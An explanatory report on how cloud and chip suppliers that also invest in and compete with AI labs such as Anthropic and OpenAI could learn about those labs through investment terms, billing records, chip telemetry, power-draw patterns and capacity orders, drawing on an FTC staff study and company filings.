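# What compute suppliers can learn about the AI labs they supply, fund and compete with

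## How suppliers came to be investors in the labs they compete with

AI labs, the companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, run those models mostly on hardware owned by other companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent chips and data centres from much larger technology firms, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These firms are compute suppliers, as are Nvidia, which designs chips, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed his AI developer xAI in 2026 and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Most of these suppliers own shares in a lab they supply, and all of them build their own AI models.

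A single firm can therefore be a lab's supplier, shareholder and rival at once. As a supplier, it sees what the lab runs and orders. As a shareholder, it may receive reports on the lab's business, and it gains when the lab prospers. As a rival, it could benefit from anything it learns in the other two roles. Supermarkets have long been both sellers and rivals of other companies' brands. They see how well each brand sells and offer competing products under their own label, but they seldom also own a large stake in the companies whose brands they stock.

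### How the deals began

Microsoft was the first to invest, backing OpenAI in July 2019 and becoming its exclusive cloud provider. By 2020 it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in early 2023 and agreed that October to add up to $2 billion. Amazon announced its own Anthropic deal in September 2023 and had pledged a total of $8 billion by November 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, later examined these arrangements, and much of what is public about their terms comes from its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

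Suppliers became investors mainly because training costs so much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few investors could provide that much. The cloud companies also had a reason to invest that a pension fund lacks, because much of the money came back to them as rent, which FTC staff call circular spending. For instance, Anthropic's September 2023 contract committed it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount Amazon initially pledged to invest. One supplier, which the staff don't name, reasoned in an internal document that it risked little even if its lab ran out of money, because it could resell the machines' capacity to other customers or use it in-house.

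The early deals tied each lab to one or two cloud providers, but those ties have since loosened. According to Fortune (2026), in late 2025 Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, the main competitor of OpenAI, which Microsoft had backed since 2019, and Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic. Amazon was then reported to be in talks to invest $10 billion or more in OpenAI. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler called this "entirely predictable" in *Conflicts & Interests in AI*, arguing that labs burning so much money will take it from anyone who has it. Amazon has also become a supplier to both labs. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 list about two gigawatts of its Trainium AI chips for OpenAI, starting in 2027, and up to five gigawatts for Anthropic (the industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws).

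Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 then made many of the holdings public. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic (2026) sold about $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before listing, describes the holders of these shares as "primarily strategic business partners". The shares generally gain voting rights only when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

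### Who holds which role

The table shows the main relationships as of late 2026. The percentages for Amazon and Google come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Supplier | Its own models | Relationship with OpenAI | Relationship with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI | Cloud supplier; owns about 27% | Sells Claude through its cloud; owns non-voting shares |
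| Amazon | Nova | Cloud supplier, with Trainium chips from 2027 | Chip and cloud supplier; sells Claude through its cloud; owns 14.6%, non-voting |
| Google | Gemini | Rival that has also sold it cloud capacity | Chip and cloud supplier; sells Claude through its cloud; owns 13.4%, non-voting |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Chip supplier | Chip supplier; owns non-voting shares |
| SpaceX | Grok | Rival | Supplier of computing capacity; not among the buyers of November 2026 |

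The table's figure of 27% for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from an undated post by Siegler, and later share issues may have diluted the stake. OpenAI is still a private company, though Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that observers expect it to list in 2027. Unlike Anthropic, it has no prospectus setting out its shareholders, so a supplier with no shareholding in the OpenAI column may still own shares. SpaceX is the only supplier in the table with no reported shareholding in either lab. Its absence from Anthropic's November sale suggests that it owns no Anthropic shares, but it could have acquired some another way.

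At the offering price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

Contracts can cap a supplier's stake in a lab. Amazon also holds loan notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it may convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Fortune reports a 15% cap on Google's stake. Such a cap, like the lack of a vote, limits a supplier's influence over the lab but doesn't directly affect what the supplier learns about it.

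Rivalry varies more than the table shows. Google's Gemini competes with Claude for many of the same business customers. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models for anyone to download, which helps it sell chips, so it has less to gain from beating a lab that buys those chips. AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC supply chips or the parts and manufacturing behind them, and now own shares, but they don't sell a large model that competes with Claude.

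In its prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, Anthropic says Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warns that the cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that could inform their own competing work. It does not allege that any of them has done so. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and list almost anything that might go wrong. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic considers the risk real enough to disclose.

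### Four kinds of information

What a supplier might learn about a lab falls into four kinds: current usage, future plans, finances and customers, and technical methods.

Current usage means how many chips the lab is running, for how long and with how much traffic. A sharp rise might mean that a large training run has started or that a new product has become popular. Information about the lab's future plans stays useful for longer than usage data, which is soon out of date. A lab has to reserve computing capacity months or years ahead and may tell a chip designer what its next models will need, so a supplier can form some idea of the lab's ambitions well before the public does.

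Finances and customers include revenue, costs, prices and the names of buyers. Technical methods include the internal design of a lab's models, the training procedure and, at the extreme, the finished model itself. A competitor could copy a training method outright, whereas a usage figure would only improve its guesses about the lab.

A cloud company that sells access to a lab's model must count customers' calls to bill them, and it can multiply those counts by the price to work out the lab's sales on that platform. It would not ordinarily know what the lab earns on a competing cloud. FTC staff make this comparison, and it is useful to ask of any item on the list whether the supplier would have known it just from hosting the lab or needed the partnership to learn it.

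Anthropic's listing has also made part of the third kind of information public. According to its prospectus, sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Details that a competing sales team would want, such as a particular customer's spending or last week's sales, remain private. OpenAI is still unlisted, so much more of its financial information remains private.

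### Access and misuse

A supplier that can see information about a lab does not necessarily exploit it, but people discussing these deals tend to assume that it does without noticing the assumption. Three different situations need to be distinguished.

Labs have agreed to share much of what their suppliers know about them. A contract may require a lab to send financial reports to an investor or license its models for the investor's own products. A supplier that builds on the lab's technology within the terms of the licence is using something it paid for, even if the resulting product competes with the lab.

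Suppliers get other information by running the service, without labs having to hand it over. A cloud provider needs metering, the automatic recording of what each customer uses, to bill its customers. It also needs telemetry to keep a data centre working. Telemetry consists of measurements of power draw, network traffic and faults, which engineers use to predict failures. FTC staff similarly distinguish information that labs must provide by contract from information that suppliers may gain by monitoring and analysing their customers' use.

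Either sort of access can lead to misuse. Suppose a lab tells a cloud company how many chips it will need next spring. The division that builds data centres needs this forecast, but a manager there forwards it to the colleagues who develop the company's own models, and they launch a product earlier because of it. Both the forwarding and the use are information leakage, which occurs when information given for supply or investment reaches the part of the supplier that competes with the lab, or when that part uses it.

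The forwarded message counts even if no one acts on it, because passing a document from one team to another can leave a record. A launch date has many causes, so an outsider could rarely show that one forecast decided it.

Some cases are harder to classify. A lab's engineers may suggest improvements to a cloud company's next AI chip, on which the cloud company later trains its own competing model. The lab agreed to the exchange and almost certainly foresaw the result, so this is better described as an accepted consequence of the partnership than as leakage. If the contract reserved the improved chip for the lab, however, it could be a breach.

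### The FTC staff study

Most of the documentary evidence about what suppliers and labs exchange comes from the FTC's staff report of January 2025. In January 2024 the agency's commissioners voted 3–0 to send compulsory orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders were issued under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand written answers from companies for research, without a specific law-enforcement aim. The companies had 45 days to respond. The agency received material until September 2024, and staff added public information up to the report's publication.

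The study covers three partnerships, Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic, which staff chose because public reporting suggested they were the largest. The companies had to hand over their agreements and the internal papers in which executives explained to one another why they wanted the deals, which no journalist or academic could have required. The study may therefore be the best source on what the contracts permitted and what suppliers hoped to gain. It also shows that some kinds of information did change hands, since several of the internal papers describe data the supplier was already receiving.

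It is much weaker as a guide to any particular company. Staff combined or anonymised the material to protect trade secrets, so a typical finding is that "at least one" partnership contained a given term, which shows that the term existed but gives little idea of how common it was. Many passages are also blacked out. In one, a supplier complains that steep discounts have led a few large customers to hoard scarce chips, but the size of the discounts is missing. A reader who combines several such findings may end up describing a supplier that does not exist, with one company's contract, another's ambitions and a third's data.

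The study also did not look for leakage in the sense above. The FTC's published summary of its orders lists agreements and their rationale, decisions about product releases and oversight, the topics of regular meetings, analyses of competition, access to key inputs, and anything the companies had given to other governments. It does not mention records of which employees had opened a lab's data. In a post accompanying the report, the FTC left open how cloud companies share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams, and what else they might gain from their "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". The absence of proven misuse from the report is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

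The report gives the views of staff, not of the Commission, and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Staff also say that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis and that its findings may not hold for other partnerships. The study had no comparison group of labs that rented computing from a cloud company without selling it shares, so it cannot measure how much more a supplier learns by investing.

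The FTC's report is becoming outdated. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain because the FTC's enforcement priorities appeared to be shifting under the Trump administration. The FTC also received the last documents in September 2024, before Microsoft and Nvidia made their commitments to Anthropic and before Amazon agreed to supply OpenAI with Trainium chips.

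## What billing records and telemetry reveal about current usage

A cloud provider meters every large customer's usage for billing, including that of labs in which it owns no shares, and customers can do little to hide their usage. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what compute suppliers could tell a government about AI development, and judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing data. A supplier able to answer a regulator's questions about a lab could also answer them for its own AI division.

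### From the machine to the invoice

When a lab rents computing power, the provider assigns it specific servers, each usually with several AI chips. The provider's management software records which customer has which servers and for how long, and the billing system multiplies that time by a price. Providers charge for on-demand servers by the second or the hour, while customers reserve others for days or months.

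Prices vary by chip type and region, so the provider has to count chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) separately for each type in each region. It also charges for storage, and it meters the data entering and leaving a cluster and bills for some of it. A series of monthly invoices could show a lab moving to a newer chip, expanding into another region or storing far more data than a year earlier. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices all this, according to Heim and colleagues, though each must have internal systems that do it accurately.

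A bill might show that a lab had 10,000 chips for a week, and telemetry would show whether they were working. An operator can measure the power and network traffic of whole servers, and can often take readings from individual chips too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine readings that Nvidia's standard monitoring software offers on all recent Nvidia chips: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in and out. An operator can collect all nine every second without measurably slowing the customer's work.

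Support requests also give the provider the customer's own account of what it was trying to do, which no sensor can measure. A lab whose training run keeps crashing may have to tell the provider's engineers how many servers the run uses, what software it depends on and when it must finish. The FTC staff found that AI developers needed technical support and met their cloud partners regularly to "resolve issues that [were] blocking" them.

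In the same report, staff give "usage metrics" as an example of what cloud companies may learn by monitoring their AI customers. The staff don't list the metrics, so most of the detail has to come from technical research.

Providers publish little about which of their employees can open these records, but the uses they disclose give some idea. Heim and colleagues list billing, marketing new services to customers, running and improving the service, detecting fraud and security problems, and meeting legal duties. Finance staff and account managers therefore probably see a lab's spending, and data-centre engineers probably see its telemetry. At a company that also builds AI models, somebody must decide how to divide scarce chips between outside customers and the company's own researchers. That person needs to know how much the lab is using, and also talks to the people who compete with it.

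### Shared clouds, dedicated clusters and chip sellers

What a supplier can measure depends on how it provides the chips. In an ordinary shared cloud, software called a hypervisor divides each physical server into several virtual ones, which different customers can rent. The provider runs the hypervisor, so it can measure each customer's use from inside the machine. The building's electricity meter is much less informative because it measures only the combined demand of everyone in the building.

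Large AI jobs usually run on servers dedicated to a single customer. If a lab fills a whole building, the electricity meter measures almost only that lab's use. The provider may know less about what happens inside the servers. With bare metal servers, the customer installs and manages all the software, and Heim and colleagues note that the provider then has difficulty measuring how busy the chips are. The provider still controls the network, so it can observe how much data passes between servers and when.

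A company that only sells chips doesn't bill for usage or collect telemetry of its own. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom, and a customer may send it logs when something breaks. The nine readings above come from Nvidia's software, but they go to whoever operates the machine. Nvidia can't tell from a sale alone whether a chip is training a model, answering users' questions or still sitting in a warehouse. Amazon and Google design chips and run them in their own data centres, so they also get the operator's data.

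### Estimating a training run from a bill

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations (single multiplications or additions) per second. The lab's bill would record 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours. To turn this into an amount of training, a supplier also needs the utilisation, meaning the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips never reach the maximum in practice, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation:

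100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The utilisation figure is a guess. If it were 30%, the total would be 2.3 × 10^26, and if it were 50%, 3.9 × 10^26, so the estimate could be off by a quarter in either direction. That is a small error for many purposes. Heim and colleagues estimate that training compute usually increases about tenfold from one generation of models to the next, so a supplier could recognise a run on the scale of a new generation even with a poor guess at utilisation.

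A chip's maximum speed is uncertain too. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. That implies a maximum of roughly 6 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, well below the 10^15 in the example above. The maximum depends partly on the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on less precise numbers. An invoice doesn't record which format the lab chose.

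Telemetry can reduce both errors if it is interpreted correctly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data centres' power demand, reports that chips in training clusters are often close to 80% utilised. That figure probably refers to how busy the chips are rather than the share of their maximum arithmetic they achieve. A supplier that put 80% into the formula would double its estimate. Counters on the chips can record the operations directly, but Heim and colleagues say it is unusual to monitor an individual customer in that much detail.

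The calculation also assumes that the lab spent all 90 days on one run, but it may have spent some of them on failed attempts, small experiments or other models. The result is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the size of any single run, for a given guess at utilisation.

### What the total leaves out

Researchers often relate training compute to model size and training data with the approximation C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, as Rahman and Tajdari note from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, so each token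 takes about six operations per parameter in total.

In the example, dividing 3.1 × 10^26 by 6 gives an N × D of about 5.2 × 10^25. A supplier can't determine N or D individually from a bill. The table shows how many training tokens would be consistent with 216 million chip-hours for models of three sizes.

| Utilisation | Total operations | Tokens for a model of 500 billion parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters | Tokens for 2 trillion parameters |
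|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 78 trillion | 39 trillion | 19 trillion |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 104 trillion | 52 trillion | 26 trillion |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 130 trillion | 65 trillion | 32 trillion |

The highest token count is nearly seven times the lowest. A model with fewer parameters costs less to run for each user, so two labs could receive identical bills and end up with products whose running costs differed several times over. A rival might narrow the range by assuming that the lab chose a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, but that assumption would come from published research and the rival's own experience. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N counts only the parameters in use, so the whole model could be much larger than the calculation suggests.

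A supplier also can't tell from the total which data the lab chose or what training methods it used. A lab with better methods can get a stronger model from the same number of operations, so even a supplier that knew C exactly would have only a rough idea of how good the finished model would be.

### Telling training from serving users

A supplier would also like to know whether a cluster is training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference). A switch from training to inference might mean that a new model is nearly ready for release, which could be commercially useful for a rival to know.

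During training, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data, then pause to combine their results before starting the next step. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about one per second. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that training chips can go from peak power to idle within milliseconds.

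Inference draws power less regularly, without a fixed cycle, because users' requests arrive at different times and the serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that fewer servers may run in step during inference, which would make the power swings smaller.

Training and inference also differ over longer periods. Training can keep chips at or near full power for several days to several months, while demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily activity. The daily cycle may be shallow, though. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares 24-hour profiles of the two, and inference varies more than training but still averages 92% of its peak. A simulation tool produced these profiles, so they are weak evidence about any real lab.

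Network traffic is another clue to whether servers are training a model or answering users' requests. During a large training run, servers exchange a lot of data with one another and very little with the internet, while servers that answer users' requests must communicate with the internet all day.

Even a cloud company with no interest in spying on labs has a reason to study these differences, because it can connect more servers to the same power supply if their power use peaks at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found about 21% spare power capacity in inference clusters but only about 3% in training clusters, where the servers peak together.

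Even outsiders can notice the rhythm of AI training. The electricity company Dominion found a swing on its grid that repeated about every two and a half seconds, and at first mistook it for a stability problem. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) attributes the swing to AI training. The company operating the data centre is much better placed to detect such patterns, since it knows which customer is in the building and can take readings at every server.

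### How accurate the methods are

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the nine chip readings distinguish training from other work. They ran 162 different jobs 1,404 times in total on nine models of Nvidia chip, and trained a program to classify the results. It was right 98.2% of the time, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. Their largest tests used eight chips, but a lab's training run may use tens of thousands.

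Measurements from outside the chip also work, though how well is less certain. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around a chip's power cables and identified training with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) followed their design with 300 new recordings, and the classifier scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the second suggests that 97% may be slightly optimistic for a different chip and sensor.

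Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter taking two readings a second would be enough to detect training runs in a whole data centre. In tests on simulated power data, their method detected at least 96% of ordinary, undisguised training runs while raising false alarms 1% of the time. They warn that other machinery with a similar power cycle would also set it off, because the method detects a regular cycle.

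Heim and colleagues were cautious about earlier experiments of this kind. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A supplier that competes with its customer can tolerate more mistakes. It knows the customer is an AI lab, it can watch the same cluster for weeks, and a wrong guess does it little harm. It may not even need a classifier, since an order for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast internal network is a strong hint that the customer plans a large training run.

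Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They learned that these providers often collect measurements from servers and clusters and use them to understand customers' jobs and so improve the service. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how they analyse this kind of information. It is therefore quite likely that a large cloud provider could tell when a lab was training a major model on its servers.

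Learning about a model's design is harder. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tried to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training from one minute of chip readings. Their best method was right 93% of the time, though it did worse on the first minute of a job, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network. All 26 were well-known published designs, and the method was trained on labelled examples of each. A cloud company could make such examples from its own models, but it would have none for a design that only the lab knows.

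A supplier can't work out the model's size from the rhythm of the cluster's power draw either. The cluster in the example above performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. If the power meter showed one training step per second, each step would take 4 × 10^19 operations, and dividing by 6 would give the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step. That product would fit a model of 1 trillion parameters with 6.7 million tokens per step, or one of 500 billion parameters with 13 million.

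### Mixed work, reinforcement learning and several suppliers

All these estimates become less accurate when a lab uses the same chips for several purposes. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a pool of chips that serves users first and trains with whatever capacity is left. Combining the two makes total power demand smoother, though sudden rises and falls remain. The 96% detection rate for a whole data centre may not hold when workloads are mixed this way, because Kimpson and colleagues assumed that one large run used nine-tenths of the computing power. Mixing is less of a problem for a provider that has readings from each server, as long as the lab runs different jobs on different servers.

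Smoothing equipment can also hide the rhythm. Jensen and colleagues designed hardware that stores energy for each rack of servers and absorbs the swings before they reach the grid. An electricity company would then see a much steadier load, but the data-centre operator could still take readings on the chips' side of the equipment.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. Producing an attempt involves the same kind of calculation as answering a user, so a training run may contain long stretches that look like inference.

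It also makes it harder to estimate training data from compute. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N. Suppose a lab learns from only a quarter of the tokens its model generates. Each token it learns from then takes 14N operations: 8N to generate four tokens and 6N to train on one. A supplier that used C = 6ND would overestimate the amount of training data by a factor of more than two. New methods can also change power and network traffic patterns, and Heim and colleagues expect that anyone classifying jobs would have to keep updating their techniques.

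When a lab divides its work among several suppliers, as Anthropic does, each supplier can work out the most computing that the runs it hosts could have used, but only the least that the lab could have used in total, because it cannot measure usage in the others' data centres. Heim and colleagues think one provider could fairly easily combine records from its own sites, but that several providers would find it much harder to combine theirs, partly because sharing customers' data could break competition law.

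A lab that uses several suppliers can hide its total computing usage from each of them better than it can hide a particular training run. When Heim and colleagues wrote, training a large model required chips in the same place, so one supplier might host a whole run even if it had only a small share of the lab's business. Public announcements about capacity, such as the gigawatt figures in Amazon's quarterly results, also help each supplier guess how much computing the lab gets elsewhere.

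### What providers' terms allow

Cloud providers' terms distinguish what a customer puts into the service from the records the provider keeps about the customer. Contracts usually call the material a customer puts in "customer content" or "customer data", and for an AI lab it includes code, training data and the model itself. Heim and colleagues, citing Amazon's customer agreement among others, report that providers will not open this material without permission unless they must do so to keep the service running or comply with the law. Providers also typically audit employees' access to it, checking who opened it, when, and whether they had authority. Code and training data don't appear in the routine records because providers design their systems so that they can't normally inspect them.

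Providers allow themselves more freedom with account and usage data. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies to summarise the practices of Amazon's cloud business, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft as of early 2024. Besides the internal uses described earlier, these providers shared some records with outside companies, for example to prevent fraud, assess credit risk or help with marketing.

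Some of these purposes are broad. An engineer who studies a lab's network traffic to design a faster network is improving the service, and the provider may later train its own model on that network. Heim and colleagues don't list developing competing models among the uses, but they don't report a ban on it either. Their summary covers standard policies, which may have changed since 2024, and a lab spending billions of dollars can negotiate stricter terms. Heim and colleagues also argue that a provider wanting to measure a customer's operations in detail should explain in its terms exactly how it will collect, store and use the results.

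Privacy law offers a lab little extra protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, protects data about individuals, and Heim and colleagues note that such laws usually put fewer limits on data about companies. A lab that wants to stop its provider's AI developers from seeing how many chip-hours it uses will mostly have to rely on its contract.

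## What capacity orders and chip design reveal about future plans

A supplier learns from a lab's orders about models that don't exist yet, while usage records only describe what the lab is doing now. Somebody has to arrange the buildings, power and chips long before the lab can train on them. They do this through capacity commitments, which are contracts to buy or supply a set amount of computing over future months or years. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that some of Anthropic's commitments last 20 years and that part of the capacity will only become available between 2028 and 2031.

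The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX says it once brought a cluster of chips online in 91 days. But a new site usually takes much longer, since it may need a grid connection as well as a building, and a new chip typically takes two years or more to design and manufacture. A lab that wants a large amount of capacity in 2028 therefore has to tell suppliers well beforehand how much it needs, when, where and on what kind of chip.

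An internal document that FTC staff quote is good evidence that one cloud company saw commercial value in knowing a lab's plans. The company called its partnership with the lab a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure" and expected it to help the company's chips, networks, software and data centres win against tough competition. Staff blacked out both companies' names. They add that such information can help a cloud company decide whether and where to build data centres, and with what capabilities. The quoted passage is about selling infrastructure and doesn't mention the supplier's own AI models, so it is not evidence that the forecasts reached the people who build those models.

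### Reading an order item by item

Suppose a lab asks a cloud company for one gigawatt of capacity at a single site, starting in March 2028, for four years.

A supplier can estimate how many chips a gigawatt of capacity would run. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents, has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and slightly more than 300 megawatts of capacity. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so a gigawatt would run about 730,000 such chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that another batch of 110,000 Nvidia chips would need a fifth of a gigawatt, and at that rate a gigawatt would run only 550,000. The supplier knows which chip the lab has ordered, so it can estimate the number more precisely than an outsider can.

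Under the assumptions of the earlier training run example (10^15 operations per second per chip, 40% utilisation and 90 days), the site could perform between 1.7 × 10^27 and 2.3 × 10^27 operations. Chips delivered in 2028 will be faster, so the true figure would be higher. As before, the site's total is an upper limit on any single run.

The start date of a capacity order suggests when a large training run might begin. If training takes about three months and testing a few more, a lab that receives its chips in March might release a model in the second half of the year. This is a weak inference, since the lab could train the model earlier on another supplier's chips and use the new site to serve customers. Sites also open late, and the supplier may then know about a delay to the lab's plans before the lab does.

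An order for one enormous site suggests that a lab plans to train models there, because large training runs need chips close together on a fast network, while a lab can serve its users from many smaller sites. This sign is unreliable, however. Colossus 1 is a single very large site, yet Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

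The type of chip a lab orders shows which hardware its software can use, and a chip with a lot of memory may be a sign of larger models. Anthropic's orders reveal less about this because, as Forlini reports, the company has built software that assigns each job to the most suitable of four chip families: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and the graphics chips of Nvidia and AMD.

A long commitment without a right to cancel suggests that the lab is confident of growth, while a short, expensive one suggests that demand grew faster than the lab forecast. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity.

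A supplier could overestimate a lab's plans from its contracts or its requests for quotes. Contracts often give a maximum, like Amazon's "up to" five gigawatts for Anthropic, and the lab may never take it all. A lab may also ask three suppliers to quote for the same gigawatt and buy it from only one. The other two still learn what the lab wanted, but not whether it bought the capacity elsewhere.

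### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google

SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic is unusually well documented because SpaceX had to describe its business to investors before listing its shares. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, but gave no price or duration. SpaceX published both two weeks later in its listing document, which said Anthropic "has agreed to pay us $1.25 billion per month through May 2029" (quoted in Willison, 2026), with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX added capacity. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

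Anthropic's contract to rent capacity from SpaceX, a competing model developer, covered two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus II. SpaceX says it was training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

By publishing the bill, SpaceX also showed Anthropic's other suppliers what Anthropic was willing to pay. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, put the number of chips at about 325,000. Dividing the monthly bill of $1.25 billion by that number gives about $3,850 per chip, or a little over $5 an hour. Amazon and Google could make the same calculation when negotiating prices with Anthropic.

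In the first version of SpaceX's filing, either party could give 90 days' notice at any time, but the final prospectus allowed this only after an initial three months. The final terms match the 180-day lease Elon Musk described on X. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need [the capacity] back" if computing became very scarce. SpaceX's lawyers similarly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, that SpaceX didn't depend on the contract. They argued that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

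If Anthropic gave notice to cancel, SpaceX would know three months before the cancellation took effect that its rival had either found capacity elsewhere or needed less.

The contract then grew quickly. In late September Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that put the SpaceX spending at up to $84.5 billion, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By the time Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, the maximum was $120.5 billion. Once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, about two and a half times the rate published in June. There are now two agreements. Neither side can cancel one until January 2027 or the other until March 2027, after which the 90-day notice period applies again.

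SpaceX had to know about each increase when it was agreed, while the public learned the new terms only in the autumn. In its quarterly report of 22 October, SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5.0 billion in three months, to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic a week later, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX could therefore have known weeks or months before the public that a competitor's need for computing had more than doubled. No public evidence shows that anyone working on Grok received or used this information.

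SpaceX confirmed a similar contract with Google in a filing on 5 June 2026. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from the filing that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and supporting equipment. The total is about $30.4 billion over 33 months. If SpaceX missed a delivery deadline of 30 September, Google could cancel after a month's grace or take fewer chips for a lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

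Google's fee comes to about $8,360 per chip per month, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in May. Google may be getting newer chips or more equipment with each one, or prices may have risen. Its reason for renting is also unclear, since it designs its own AI chips and rents them to others. It might be short of its own chips, or its cloud customers might want Nvidia's. SpaceX may know more from its negotiations with Google, but outsiders can't tell from the published terms.

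### Anthropic's commitments in total

Anthropic's prospectus also revealed how much computing it has ordered from all its suppliers. The totals in news reports range from $475 billion to almost $900 billion, mostly because the reports counted different things at different dates.

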